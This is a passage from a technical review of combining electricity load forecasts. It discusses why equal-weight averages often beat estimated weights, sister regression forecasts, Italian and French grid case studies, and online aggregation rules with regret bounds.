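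*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general theory. Estimated weights are random, because another sample would have given different ones, but the usual derivation treats them as fixed. This randomness usually increases the variance of the combination. It can also introduce a bias even when every member is unbiased, because weights and forecasts computed from the same data may be correlated. If member 1 tends to get more weight when its forecast is higher than member 2's, the combined forecast will be too high on average.

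In a simulation, Claeskens and colleagues combined two forecasts using weights estimated from 30 observations, and repeated this a million times for each setting. The bias was negligible, so nearly all the loss came from the extra variance. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights, close to the $1/T$ in the formula above. Inverse-error weights raised it by at most about 1%. When one forecast was clearly worse, both kinds of estimated weights beat equal weights, by up to about 15%.

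### How much is there to gain?

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would be little better than equal weights. *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examines how large that gain can be. With $m$ members and $T$ observations, estimating the weights by least squares raises the expected squared error by a proportion of about $(m-1)/T$, so with seven members and 100 observations the increase is about 6%.

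Elliott and Liao examined what gains are plausible, starting from professional forecasts of US growth, whose errors are positively correlated and similar in variance. They generated random sets of correlations with those properties and kept only the sets in which no member's best weight was negative. The best weights usually lowered the squared error by less than 5% relative to equal weights. With seven members and 100 observations, nearly all of the possible gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights, and with 200 observations about 90% still were.

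Equal weights can also be optimal when the members aren't interchangeable. They are optimal whenever every row of the members' error covariance matrix has the same sum, which means that every member's error has the same covariance with the group's average error.

Under the same restrictions, the gain from weighting is largest when some members have uncorrelated errors and the rest nearly duplicate one another. The best weights are then equal for the uncorrelated members and zero for the others, so even in this case the forecaster only needs to decide which members to keep.

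These conclusions depend on the restrictions. When Elliott and Liao allowed the best weights to be negative, estimated weights often beat the average with only 100 observations. With real forecasts, the average beat estimated weights on new data in about half of the 6,648 groups of three economists who had forecast at least 40 or so of the same quarters.

The Italian load forecasts described earlier allow a similar check on demand. The errors reported for 2019 imply that the best fixed weights summing to one, in hindsight, were about 63% on the regression and 37% on the grid operator's forecast. These would have lowered the RMSE only from 0.88 GW with equal weights to about 0.86 GW, so averaging had already achieved most of the improvement possible with such weights.

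### Matching the best member or beating it

Qian and colleagues argue that estimation error is only part of the explanation, because people combine forecasts with two different aims. Sometimes one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, and the aim is to match it without knowing which one it is. They call this combining for adaptation. They use "combining for improvement" for cases where the forecasts contain different information and a combination can beat all of them.

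Trying to improve on the best member adds more error than trying to match it. With $K$ members and $T$ observations, the unavoidable extra error in matching the best member is of the order of $\log(K)/T$. For matching the best weighted combination, it is of the order of $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when the record is long. With ten members and 1,000 observations, the second formula gives a value about 20 times the first, although both leave out constant factors.

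Estimated weights can lose to equal weights simply because the method used to estimate them was built for the wrong aim. Qian and colleagues compared regression weights with AFTER, a method that shifts weight towards whichever member has the best record. In one simulation, one member was essentially the true model and the other was a constant. AFTER did well, while regression lost to the plain average when the load-like series was mostly noise. In another simulation, each member used one of two independent drivers. AFTER lost to the average because it is designed to match a single member, and regression won as long as the drivers explained enough of the variation.

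### Shifts, selection and weak tests

Weights also fail when the past is a poor guide. Hendry and Clements show that averaging may beat estimated weights when the process behind the data shifts suddenly and every model is wrong in its own way. Qian and colleagues simulated a series of 150 observations whose behaviour changed twice. These are the mean squared errors relative to the equal-weight average, depending on how much history went into the weights:

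| History used | Regression weights | Inverse-error weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6% | +0.5% | +4.7% |
| Last 40 observations | +6.0% | −0.8% | −0.9% |
| Last 20 observations | +64% | −2.0% | −4.8% |

Discarding old data removes misleading evidence but leaves less data for estimating the weights. Removing misleading evidence mattered more for the two cautious methods, while having less data mattered much more for regression. Another way to respond to changing conditions is to update the weights after each observation.

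The choice of members can favour the average too. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that equal weights treat the forecasts as exchangeable. That is reasonable once the bad ones have been removed, which researchers often do before comparing methods. Qian and colleagues ranked 20 regression models and combined either the top 10% or larger shares of them. In one setting, AFTER's error was only 0.2% below the average's with the top 10% of models, but 5.5% below it with the top 80%. The error of regression weights rose from 1.7% to 15% above the average's with the larger pool, because there were more weights to estimate. In other simulations, adding a useless member or an exact copy of an existing one made the average worse and hardly affected AFTER. Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since researchers may be less inclined to mention the average when it does badly.

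A finding of "no significant difference" between two sets of weights is weak evidence that they are equally good. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasts whose best weights were 25% and 75%, and tested whether estimated weights beat equal ones, using half of each sample for fitting and half for testing. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the standard test detected the difference less than half the time.

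Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the fact that forecasters normally fit the members first and the weights afterwards. Uncertainty about the members' coefficients is then much larger than the effect of changing the weights. In large samples, errors in the weights contribute almost nothing to the variation in measured accuracy. This is compatible with a loss of accuracy of $1/T$, which soon becomes too small to detect in a test. They propose fitting the members and the weights together in one step, which removed the puzzle in their example of daily share returns. This requires access to the models, so it can't be used on forecasts bought from a supplier. It also makes the members depend on one another, which makes the combination a hybrid in the sense used here.

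### Remedies

Most remedies limit how far the weights can move. The simplest is to forbid negative weights. In the two-member example, a forecaster who estimated the correlation as 0.97 would then give the worse member a weight of zero instead of −28%. Wang and colleagues report early comparisons in which non-negative regression weights were at least as accurate as the simple average and better than other regression weights. However, this constraint also rules out negative weights that are justified.

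Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equality:

$$w_i=\frac{\lambda}{m}+(1-\lambda)\hat w_i .$$

Here $\lambda=0$ keeps the estimated weights and $\lambda=1$ gives equal weights. In the example with 30 days of data, $\lambda=0.73$ gives the lowest RMSE, 997 MW, compared with 999 MW for equal weights and 1,009 MW for the unshrunk estimates. The ideal $\lambda$ depends on the true best weights, so the forecaster has to estimate or guess it.

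Dropping members is a blunter version of the same idea. Wang and colleagues describe a two-stage method by Diebold and Shin that first sets some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality. Another method, by Lichtendahl and Winkler, removes members that do worse than a naive forecast and screens out pairs with highly correlated errors. Elliott and Liao propose trying every possible subset of members and averaging the one with the lowest past error. Their simulations compare several remedies. These are the mean squared errors for seven equally accurate members and 100 past observations:

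| Method | Near-duplicates present | Random correlations, best weights not negative | Random correlations, negative weights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, if known | 1.250 | 1.404 | 1.313 |
| Equal weights | 1.375 | 1.427 | 1.469 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.330 | 1.495 | 1.398 |
| Inverse-error weights | 1.376 | 1.428 | 1.470 |
| Shrunk weights | 1.360 | 1.426 | 1.464 |
| Best past subset | 1.302 | 1.464 | 1.465 |

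In the first column, three of the seven members nearly duplicate one another, and choosing a subset works best. In the second, no method beats equal weights by a meaningful amount. In the third, the estimated weights are clearly best. Shrinkage is never worse than equal weights, but its gains are modest. The test could not show any benefit from inverse-error weights, because Elliott and Liao gave all members the same error variance.

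Because these simulations keep correlations constant, they leave out one risk of dropping models from a combination. A model that added nothing before a sudden shift may be the best one after it, so Hendry and Clements caution against keeping only the models that were useful in the past.

Finally, a forecaster can include the equal-weight average among the forecasts being combined. Qian and colleagues first compute the plain average, a combination with regression weights and one with AFTER. They then combine these three using AFTER again, so that the result stays close to whichever is doing best. They tested this on US surveys of inflation, growth and unemployment from 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters. Regression weights produced mean squared errors 64–117% above the average's. The initial weights were estimated from the first 25% of the 89-quarter record, which gave barely more observations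 than weights. The two-level method ranged from 10% better than the average to 3% worse.

### When estimated weights should win

The two-member formulas give a rough idea of how much data is enough. Let $k=\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. Estimated weights have a lower expected squared error than equal weights when the number of independent past errors exceeds

$$T=\frac{4k^2(1-r^2)}{(k^2-1)^2}.$$

| Worse member's standard deviation relative to the better one's | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
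|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1,910 | 1,300 | 480 |
| 1.05 | 315 | 214 | 80 |
| 1.10 | 82 | 56 | 21 |
| 1.20 | 22 | 15 | under 10 |

Estimated weights need years of daily data to beat equal weights when the members differ by 2%, but only weeks when they differ by 20%. The smallest figures are very approximate because the formula assumes a reasonably large sample.

Estimated weights can beat the average and still lose to the better member used alone. At a correlation of 0.9 and a ratio of 1.10, the best weights give the worse member only 4%. Estimated weights beat the average after 21 observations but need about 2,300 to beat the better member. In this case, a forecaster who already knows which member is better should use it alone.

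Load forecasters have far more data than economists who work with quarterly surveys, so their estimated weights are more likely to beat equal weights. But a forecast that is too high at 14:00 is usually still too high at 15:00, so a year's 8,760 hourly errors contain much less information than 8,760 independent ones would. If each day counted as roughly one independent observation, estimating weights for ten members from a year of data would raise the RMSE by a little over 1%. Estimating separate weights for winter and summer would leave half as many days for each set and roughly double that increase. The calculation assumes that the members' relative accuracy stays the same, but a lockdown, a new weather model or a rapid spread of electric heating could change it.

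## Tests on past grid demand

Whether an average beats its best member depends on how accurate the members are and how correlated their errors are. Forecasters measure both by comparing forecasts with real demand, usually in back-tests with separate periods for training, validation and testing.

Liu (2015), in *Combining sister load forecasts*, a master's thesis, provides a well-documented example. It uses hourly load from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014, a public contest, and the mean temperature of 25 weather stations. The test ran as follows:

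1. Fit regressions on two or three years of data ending in 2007, and choose their temperature variables by their accuracy in 2008.
2. Replay 2008, forecasting one day at a time from a window of past data that moves forward with the date.
3. Combine the resulting eight forecasts in 13 ways and compare the errors for 2008.
4. Apply the most accurate combination to 2009, and compare it with the best single forecast and the equal-weight average.

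These are the errors, as MAPE in percent:

| | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eight members' errors | 4.650 | 5.281 |
| Best member | 4.575 | 5.013 |
| Equal-weight average | 4.385 | 5.081 |
| Regression weights from the last 50 days | 4.299 | 4.545 |

The equal-weight average beat the best member by 4% in 2008 and lost to it by 1.4% in 2009, so a test on only one of those years would have missed the reversal. The same member was best in both years, and a forecaster who chose it based on the 2008 results would have beaten that average in 2009.

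Differences in the members' accuracy probably explain much of the reversal. The worst member's error was 4% above the best member's in 2008 and 9% above it in 2009. When the errors of two forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them no longer improves on the better one once the other's error is about 5% larger. The average's error was still below the mean of the members' errors in both years, as it must be.

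### Sister forecasts

Liu's eight members are "sister" forecasts, which come from regressions that share one structure but differ in how the forecaster selected the variables. Each regression models load using the month, day of the week, hour and a temperature curve whose shape can vary by month and hour. The forecaster then adds temperatures from earlier hours and average temperatures over earlier days, since buildings warm up and cool down slowly.

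Liu searched 392 combinations of these extra temperature variables under four rules. The forecaster can fit one regression to all hours or a separate regression for each hour of the day, and in either case can use the same extra variables for every hour or choose them hour by hour. Applying the four rules to two lengths of training data gives eight forecasts. Producing them takes little extra work, because a forecaster who selects variables carefully has to run most of these regressions anyway. Liu recommends them to utilities that lack the staff or software for several different techniques.

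Liu, Liu and Hong (2015) averaged the forecasts of four sister models in *Sister models for load forecast combination*, an earlier test on data from the same competition. The average had an error 2% to 10% lower than each model's. The 2% is the margin over the model that turned out to be best, and a margin that small could easily disappear in another year, as the one in the thesis did.

Nowotarski, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Improving short term load forecast accuracy via combining sister forecasts*, added a second case study, using data from ISO New England, a grid operator in the north-eastern United States. They compared 11 ways of combining: three kinds of arithmetic average, four kinds of regression, one weighting by past performance and three machine-learning methods. In both case studies, combining sisters gave a significantly lower MAPE than the benchmark methods. (The sisters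 can also serve as inputs for forecasting quantiles of demand, as in Liu, Nowotarski and colleagues' *Probabilistic load forecasting via Quantile Regression Averaging on sister forecasts*.)

Liu's thesis ranks the methods in detail for 2008. For methods with an adjustable setting, the table shows the version with the lowest error that year.

| Method | MAPE (%) | Against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
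| Regression weights, last 50 days | 4.299 | −2.0% |
| Average without the worst member | 4.382 | −0.1% |
| Inverse-error weights | 4.385 | 0.0% |
| Equal-weight average | 4.385 | – |
| Median | 4.440 | +1.3% |
| Member that was best on an earlier day | 4.545 | +3.6% |
| Best single member | 4.575 | +4.3% |
| Member that was best at the same hour of an earlier day | 4.583 | +4.5% |

Most of the differences are tiny. Inverse-error weights were bound to be close to equal weights because the sister forecasts were about equally accurate. Switching to whichever sister forecast had recently been most accurate gave almost no improvement over using the best one all year, presumably because which of eight similar forecasts is most accurate on any one day is largely luck.

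Regression was the exception, but it needed enough data. With weights estimated from the last 10 days, its MAPE was 4.606%, worse than that of the best sister forecast. It became more accurate than the equal-weight average only when the window reached 36 days. In 2009, with a 50-day window, its error was 9% lower than that of the best sister forecast and 11% lower than that of the equal-weight average.

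That is a large gain for models this similar, and I think some of it may have little to do with combining.

The eight sister models use the calendar and temperature but no recent load. The regression that combines them uses 50 days of recent load, and its constant term can correct an error that all eight share. Regressing load on the best sister model's forecast alone over the same 50 days would have shown how much of the gain came from this updating, but the thesis does not include that comparison.

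### Trimmed and winsorised averages

Two variants of the plain mean limit the influence of extreme forecasts. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest forecasts and averages the rest. A winsorised mean replaces the lowest forecast with the second lowest and the highest with the second highest, then averages all of them. Suppose the forecasts are 960, 1,000, 1,010, 1,040 and 1,240 MW. The plain mean is 1,050 MW, the trimmed mean 1,017 MW, the winsorised mean 1,018 MW and the median 1,010 MW. With more forecasts, a forecaster can trim or replace several at each end.

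Trimmed and winsorised means help most when the individual forecasts vary a lot, according to work by Jose and Winkler that Liu reviews. Sister forecasts vary little, and neither method beat the plain mean in the thesis. Liu reports a MAPE of 4.440% for the trimmed mean and 4.389% for the winsorised mean. But the hourly errors printed for the winsorised mean average about 4.46%, so it is unclear which of the two was more accurate.

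Trimming has more room to help with neural networks, because training the same network twice can produce noticeably different forecasts and one odd run can shift the mean. *load forecasting accuracy through combination of trimmed forecast* describes a test that used a validation set to choose how many network forecasts to remove. The trimmed averages beat individual networks in almost 70% of cases. Because the test compared them with single networks, much of that advantage could come from averaging rather than trimming.

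### Why such similar models gain at all

The correlation formula gives a rough idea of how similar the sisters' errors were. In 2008 the average's MAPE was 5.7% below the sisters' mean MAPE. If RMSE fell in the same proportion and the sisters were equally good, the correlation between their errors was about 0.87. At that correlation, averaging any number of sisters could lower the error by at most 6.5%, so averaging eight had already achieved most of the possible gain. For 2009, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.92 and a limit of 4.3%.

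Theory therefore predicts a gain of this size for very similar models. Part of the gain probably comes from reducing the role of chance in selecting variables. When hundreds of candidate regressions have nearly the same error, chance variation in the data determines which one has the lowest, and averaging several of the best makes the forecast depend less on that variation. For example, one sister model was the most accurate in every hour from the third to the eighth of the day in 2008, but in none of those hours in 2009.

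Liu also combined the sister models' forecasts in pairs, with weights based on their error variances and correlation. Each of the seven best pairs, out of 28, combined a regression fitted to all hours with a set of regressions fitted separately to each hour. Pairing models that were fitted differently apparently helped more than pairing models that used different temperatures. The best pair, with an error of 4.415%, was still less accurate than the average of all eight models.

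### Adding a second forecast to the Italian grid operator's

Incremona and De Nicolao averaged forecasts that differed much more from each other, combining Terna's with those from regressions that used no weather data. They fitted each regression on one year and tested it on the next, for 2017, 2018 and 2019. The regressions are "regularised", meaning that fitting penalises large or uneven coefficients. Without a penalty, forecasting each of the day's 96 quarter-hours from all 96 of the day before takes 9,216 coefficients.

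The results for the smoothed regression show how strongly the benchmark affects the apparent benefit:

| Test year | Terna, MAPE (%) | Regression | Average | Average against Terna | Average against the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.16 | 1.97 | 1.66 | −23% | −16% |
| 2018 | 2.41 | 1.92 | 1.71 | −29% | −11% |
| 2019 | 2.53 | 1.84 | 1.73 | −32% | −6% |

The average's advantage over Terna's forecasts grew every year. Its advantage over the better of the two individual forecasts shrank, because Terna's forecasts were getting worse while the regression's were improving.

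The choice of a single forecast for 2018, based on 2017 results, depends on the error measure. By MAPE, the regression did best in 2017, and the average beat it by 11% in 2018. By RMSE, Terna's forecast did best in 2017 by a small margin, and the average beat it by 23% in 2018. Incremona and De Nicolao also had Terna's forecasts for 2015 and 2016, but judged them too biased to use as a benchmark. Including those years would probably have made the improvement over Terna look even larger.

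Even the regression without a penalty was useful in an average. Its MAPE in 2017 was 22% higher than Terna's, but averaging the two forecasts gave a MAPE 13% lower than Terna's. This regression was about as inaccurate as the stripped-down one described earlier, with an RMSE of 1.41 GW against 1.40 GW. But averaging it with Terna's forecast gave an RMSE 9% below Terna's, while the stripped-down regression gave only a 3% reduction. These figures imply that its errors had a correlation with Terna's of roughly 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the stripped-down regression. It probably helped more because an overfitted model makes many errors that are essentially noise, which averaging is best at removing.

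### Combining across zones

In *Energy load forecasting using Terna public data*, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2025) combined Terna's forecast with a much weaker one, which assumes that load in each quarter-hour will match the same quarter-hour of the previous day, even if that day was a Sunday. They tested the combination on every day of 2024, for Italy and its seven electricity market zones, and re-estimated the weights each day from the previous four weeks of data.

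Their most successful method weights the forecasts for all zones together. Let $T_i$ be Terna's forecast for zone $i$ and $N_i$ yesterday's load there. Ordinary weighting moves Terna's forecast part of the way towards $N_i$. The joint method also uses the differences in the other zones, which amounts to

$$\hat y_i=T_i+\sum_j b_{ij}\,(N_j-T_j).$$

The coefficient $b_{ii}$ is the weight on the zone's own load yesterday. The other coefficients let a difference in one zone alter the forecast for another, which can help when errors in neighbouring zones are correlated. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo derive the coefficients from the covariances of past errors. They treat one member's error in one zone as uncorrelated with the other member's error in a different zone, and shrink the remaining covariance estimates to make them more stable. The forecast for Italy is the sum of the zone forecasts.

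The table gives the results for Italy. The last two columns show the share of the 96 quarter-hours in which a method was significantly better or worse than Terna at the 5% level.

| Method | MAE relative to Terna | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load alone | 4.67 | 0% | 100% |
| Equal weights | 2.54 | 0% | 100% |
| Separate weights, from error variances | 1.00 | 42% | 36% |
| Separate weights, also using covariances | 1.00 | 43% | 31% |
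| Separate weights, then adjusted so that zones add up | 0.98 | 66% | 2% |
| All zones weighted together | 0.93 | 72% | 4% |

Equal weights performed badly because yesterday's load was a far less accurate forecast than Terna's. Every estimated weighting did better, but weighting each series separately only matched Terna's accuracy overall, with gains at some times of day and losses at others. The joint method lowered the error by 7.1% for Italy and by 6% to 7% in every zone. Separate weights lowered the error by about 4% in Sardinia, where the error from using yesterday's load was only 2.2 times Terna's.

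Anyone choosing between these two members in advance would have chosen Terna, so the 7% is a gain over the realistic alternative. But the test covers only one year, and errors in neighbouring quarter-hours are closely related, so the 72% does not represent 69 independent confirmations. The method also needs all of the previous day's load data, so a retailer could use the forecast to adjust its position during the day, but not to buy power on a market that closed the day before.

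### Recorded weather and forecast weather

Many back-tests give the models recorded temperatures instead of forecasts. Liu's thesis does this, and Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, finds that most academic studies do too, often because old weather forecasts are hard to obtain. Using recorded weather understates each model's error. It can also exaggerate the benefit of averaging, because it removes the weather-forecast error that the models would share. Future information can also enter less visibly, for example when a researcher splits the whole demand record into components before dividing it into training and test periods.

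Suppose two models have uncorrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 800 MW. In a back-test with recorded weather, averaging the two forecasts lowers the RMSE from 800 to 566 MW, or by 29%. In real use, both models receive the same temperature forecast, which adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 600 MW. Each model's RMSE is then 1,000 MW, and averaging lowers it to 825 MW, or by only 18%.

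Fay and Ringwood (2010), in *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, used Irish load data for working days from January to March. They built four neural networks. One used temperature, one used wind and cloud, one used only past load, and one used all of these. They then combined the four forecasts with weights based on the variances and covariances of the forecasts' errors.

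Few archived weather forecasts were available, so Fay and Ringwood simulated them. Irish temperature forecasts tend to stay too high or too low for long periods, often until the next weather front arrives. Unlike independent random errors, these persistent errors don't largely cancel in a daily mean temperature. Fay and Ringwood therefore identified the turning points in the recorded weather and gave each stretch between them its own error in level and shape, plus a random error.

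With recorded weather, the temperature network and the network with all inputs were the best members. With simulated forecasts, the error variances and covariances of the three weather-based networks rose, and the network using only past load became the best member, with a MAPE of 2.27%. The combination's MAPE was 2.15%, about 5% lower, and its advantage was statistically significant at the 5% level in 23 of the 24 hours.

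That result depended on how Fay and Ringwood estimated the weights. They trained the networks on recorded weather, so that the networks could learn the true relationship between weather and load, but estimated the weights with simulated weather forecasts. When they estimated the weights with recorded weather too, the combination did considerably worse, because too much weight went to members that errors in the weather forecasts would make less accurate.

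They estimate the deterioration caused by weather forecast errors at about 1%, and note that earlier studies of other grids attributed between 17% and 60% of load forecast errors to the weather forecast. The Irish figure covers one season and is based on simulated errors. Li used real temperature forecasts for a medium-sized US utility. Choosing the load model by its past accuracy with those forecasts, instead of with recorded temperatures, improved accuracy by 2.4% on average and 3.1% in the hours when load was most sensitive to temperature.

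### Choosing the best combination afterwards

Testing many combinations on the same data and reporting the best one exaggerates its accuracy, because its result is partly due to chance. Suppose all the combinations are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured MAPE independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. On average, the best of ten will look about 0.08 points better than it is, and the best of a hundred about 0.13 points. The effect is smaller for real combinations of the same members, because their chance shifts tend to be correlated.

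Liu tested 13 methods on data from 2008, in 285 versions counting every setting. One inverse-error method had its lowest error, 4.385%, when its weights came from the errors 16 days earlier. Using 15 or 17 days gave errors of 4.402% and 4.398%, and there is no obvious reason why 16 should work best. The regression's best window is more believable, because the regression's error fell fairly steadily as the window grew to about 50 days and changed little after that. The average without the worst member has a different problem, because Liu identified that member from its errors in 2008 and then tested the average on the same year.

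The 2009 regression result avoids this bias because Liu had fixed the 50-day window before the test. Of the other methods, only the equal-weight average has 2009 results, so the rest are ranked on the same year used to tune them.

The number of methods can also grow while a paper is under review. The 2015 working paper by Nowotarski and colleagues compared eight combinations, and the published version compared 11. Hong (2016) recounts in a blog post that one reviewer had asked for a machine-learning method. Adding methods does no harm if the authors report all of them.

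Picking the best model after the test matters less when the alternatives give similar results. In the Italian tests for 2017, averaging Terna's forecast with that of any of the four main regularised regressions gave a MAPE 20% to 23% lower than Terna's alone, so that choice could have added at most three percentage points to the reported gain.

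## Weights revised every day: experiments at the French utility EDF

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo re-estimated their weights every day from the previous four weeks of errors. Online aggregation also revises the weights after each observation, but with a fixed formula that needs no regression or estimate of error correlations. Researchers at EDF, France's dominant electricity supplier, and at French universities have applied it to load since about 2008. Their main study is *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012).

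### Two days with three members

The basic rule repeats four steps.

1. Each member forecasts the load.
2. The combination is the weighted mean of these forecasts. On the first day all weights are equal.
3. The actual load becomes known, which gives each member a loss, here its squared error.
4. Each weight is multiplied by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$, and all weights are then rescaled to sum to one.

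The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly one day's errors change the weights. In this example, $\eta$ is 0.1 per GW², and the actual load is 51 GW on the first day and 54 GW on the second.

| | A | B | C | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, day 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | |
| Forecast (GW) | 50 | 53 | 54 | 52.33 |
| Squared error | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1.78 |
| Multiplier | 0.905 | 0.670 | 0.407 | |
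| Weight, day 2 | 45.7% | 33.8% | 20.5% | |
| Forecast (GW) | 56 | 54 | 55 | 55.12 |
| Squared error | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Multiplier | 0.670 | 1 | 0.905 | |
| Weight, day 3 | 36.9% | 40.8% | 22.4% | |

With a learning rate of 1, A would have had 95% of the weight on day 2, when its forecast was the worst of the three. With a rate of 0.001, the weights would hardly have moved.

The weights on day 3 depend only on the members' total losses, which are 5, 4 and 10. An error from two years ago therefore counts as much as one from yesterday.

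### Regret and its bound

Regret is the combination's total loss minus a member's total loss over the same rounds. The combination's total in the example is 3.03, so its regret against B, the best member, is −0.97. A negative regret means the combination did better.

Suppose there are $N$ members and $T$ rounds, and the members' losses in any one round differ by at most $L$. The regret against every member, including the best one in hindsight, is then at most

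$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta L^2T}{2}.$$

The first term is the extra loss from starting without knowing which member is good, and it shrinks as the learning rate rises. The second is the extra loss from overreacting to individual days. The rate that minimises their sum is $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(L^2T)}$, which gives a bound of $L\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. The average bound per day falls as the record grows, halving when the number of days quadruples. Going from 10 members to 100 raises the bound by only 41%.

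The bound holds for any sequence of demand because it follows from arithmetic on the losses. Consider the sum of the weights if nobody rescaled them. It can't be smaller than the best member's own weight. It also shrinks every round, and the larger the combination's loss, the more it has to shrink, because the squared error of a weighted mean never exceeds the weighted mean of the squared errors. Together these facts give

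$$\frac1N e^{-\eta\,(\text{best member's total loss})}\;\le\;\text{sum of weights}\;\le\;e^{-\eta\,(\text{combination's total loss})+\eta^2L^2T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound, with an 8 in place of the 2. The looser constant also covers members that don't forecast every day. The derivation doesn't require demand to follow a stable pattern, so the bound also holds during a lockdown.

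The bound does not guarantee that the combined forecast will be accurate, beat the best member, or do well in any particular week. If every member is 3 GW too high, the combined forecast is too. The bound can also be extremely loose. In the Slovak data described below, load never exceeded 1,020 MW, so in principle two squared errors could differ by 1,020². With 35 members and 1,095 days, the bound allows an RMSE of about 290 MW, although the best member's was 30 MW. The case for using the rule to forecast load therefore depends on tests.

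### Mixtures, switches and part-time members

The basic rule competes with the best single member, but a fixed mixture of members is often better than any of them. The gradient version competes with the best fixed mixture, meaning the best constant weights that are non-negative and sum to one. It replaces each member's squared error with

$$2\,(\hat y-y)\,f_i ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the combination, $y$ the actual load and $f_i$ the member's forecast. When the combination was too high, members with lower forecasts gain weight, whatever their own errors. Suppose two members are always 1 GW too high and a third is always 2 GW too low. The basic rule gradually drops the third because its squared error is the largest. The gradient version moves it towards a weight of one third, at which the errors cancel exactly.

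Fixed-share rules are measured against a best member that changes over time. After the usual update, the rule takes a small share $\alpha$ of every member's weight and divides the total equally among all members. With 24 members and a share of 5%, no weight can fall below 0.2%. Under the basic rule, a member that has done badly for years may have a weight of one in a million, and to catch up it would need a lead in later losses more than twice as large as a member at 0.2% would need. The bound for fixed-share rules grows with the number of switches in the sequence of best members, so it is useful only if switches are rare compared with rounds.

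Some members, such as a model built for winter, forecast only on certain days. Researchers call these "sleeping" or "specialized" experts. When a member makes no forecast, the rule rescales the other members' weights to sum to one. The absent member's regret doesn't change, because regret counts only the days on which that member forecast. If C had made no forecast on day 2 of the example, A and B would have had weights of 57% and 43%. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) describes a simple way to add part-time members to any ordinary rule, by assigning an absent member the combination's loss for that day.

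When a forecast is included in a combination only some of the time, someone normally has to know beforehand when it will be useful. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) instead trains boosted regression trees to identify when to include forecasts that are poor on average. It applies the method to temperature, not load.

### The Slovak and French experiments

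EDF's Slovak subsidiary supplied hourly forecasts from 35 ensemble members for 2005 to 2007, but did not explain how the members worked. Devaine and colleagues treated each hour of the day as a separate series and reported only 11:00 to 12:00, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. That gives 1,095 forecasts, one a day, of a load with a median of 703 MW.

The researchers knew the French models well because they had built them, using data from September 2002 to August 2007. Fifteen were variants of EDF's operational regression, with different responses to temperature or different corrections for the past week's errors. Eight were additive models, and one searched for similar days in the past and used no weather data. The test used half-hourly data from September 2007 to August 2008, when the median load was 56 GW. EDF needs its forecasts at noon for the next 24 hours, so the combining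 rules could update the weights only once a day.

These are the RMSEs. "Tuned online" means that the rule chose its settings during the test from past results only.

| | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Best member in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Equal weights | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Basic rule, tuned online | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Gradient rule, tuned online | 28.4 | 0.640 |
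| Fixed-share rule, tuned online | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Gradient fixed-share rule, tuned online | 28.5 | 0.623 |

The basic rule matched equal weights in France and improved on them by only about 1% in Slovakia. The other three rules beat equal weights by 8% to 11% in Slovakia and 9% to 14% in France. They also beat the best fixed mixture, which is possible because their weights change during the test.

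A different rule won in each country, so quoting only the winners' results would slightly overstate how well the method works. But a forecaster who chose the fixed-share rule based on the Slovak results would still have beaten equal weights in France by 9%.

The paper gives two RMSEs for the best fixed mixture in France, 0.683 GW in its table of benchmarks and 0.696 GW in the text. All three of the better rules beat both figures, but the size of the improvement depends on which is used. The paper's conclusion puts it at about 15%. Against the table's figure, the best rule tuned online improved on the mixture by 9%. The improvement is only 14% even with the higher figure and the best settings chosen in hindsight, which gave an RMSE of 0.598 GW.

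Fixed-share rules could improve on constant weights because the best French member changed often. Someone who knew the outcomes in advance and could switch between members 50 times in the 15,360 half-hours would have had an error of 0.534 GW.

The starting weights affected the basic rule's accuracy. If every model starts with the same weight, the 15 variants of the operational regression hold 63% of the total. When Devaine and colleagues instead gave each of the three kinds of model a third of the weight, the basic rule's RMSE fell from 0.724 to 0.696 GW. The gradient rule's RMSE barely changed, at 0.644 GW.

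### Why equal weights lost in Slovakia and won in France

Part of the explanation is how the study measured part-time members. The equal-weight average has to forecast every day, while a member's RMSE covers only the days on which it made a forecast. A member that skips hard days has a lower RMSE than it would if it had to forecast them.

Devaine and colleagues also computed the error of the equal-weight average with each round counted in proportion to the number of members that forecast in it. In Slovakia this lowered the RMSE from 31.1 to 30.7 MW, so the days with many active members were easier than average. Good Slovak members tended to drop out when forecasting was difficult, which made the best of them look more accurate than they were. In France the same calculation raised the RMSE from 0.724 to 0.748 GW. Twelve variants of the French regression differed from the main versions only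 in how they treated heating, so they forecast only outside summer, and their errors come from the harder part of the year.

The comparison between equal weights and the best member is therefore not entirely like for like in either country. The members' diversity probably mattered too, because averaging helps most when errors differ. The French set deliberately included three kinds of model. The design of the Slovak members is unknown, so nobody can check how diverse they were.

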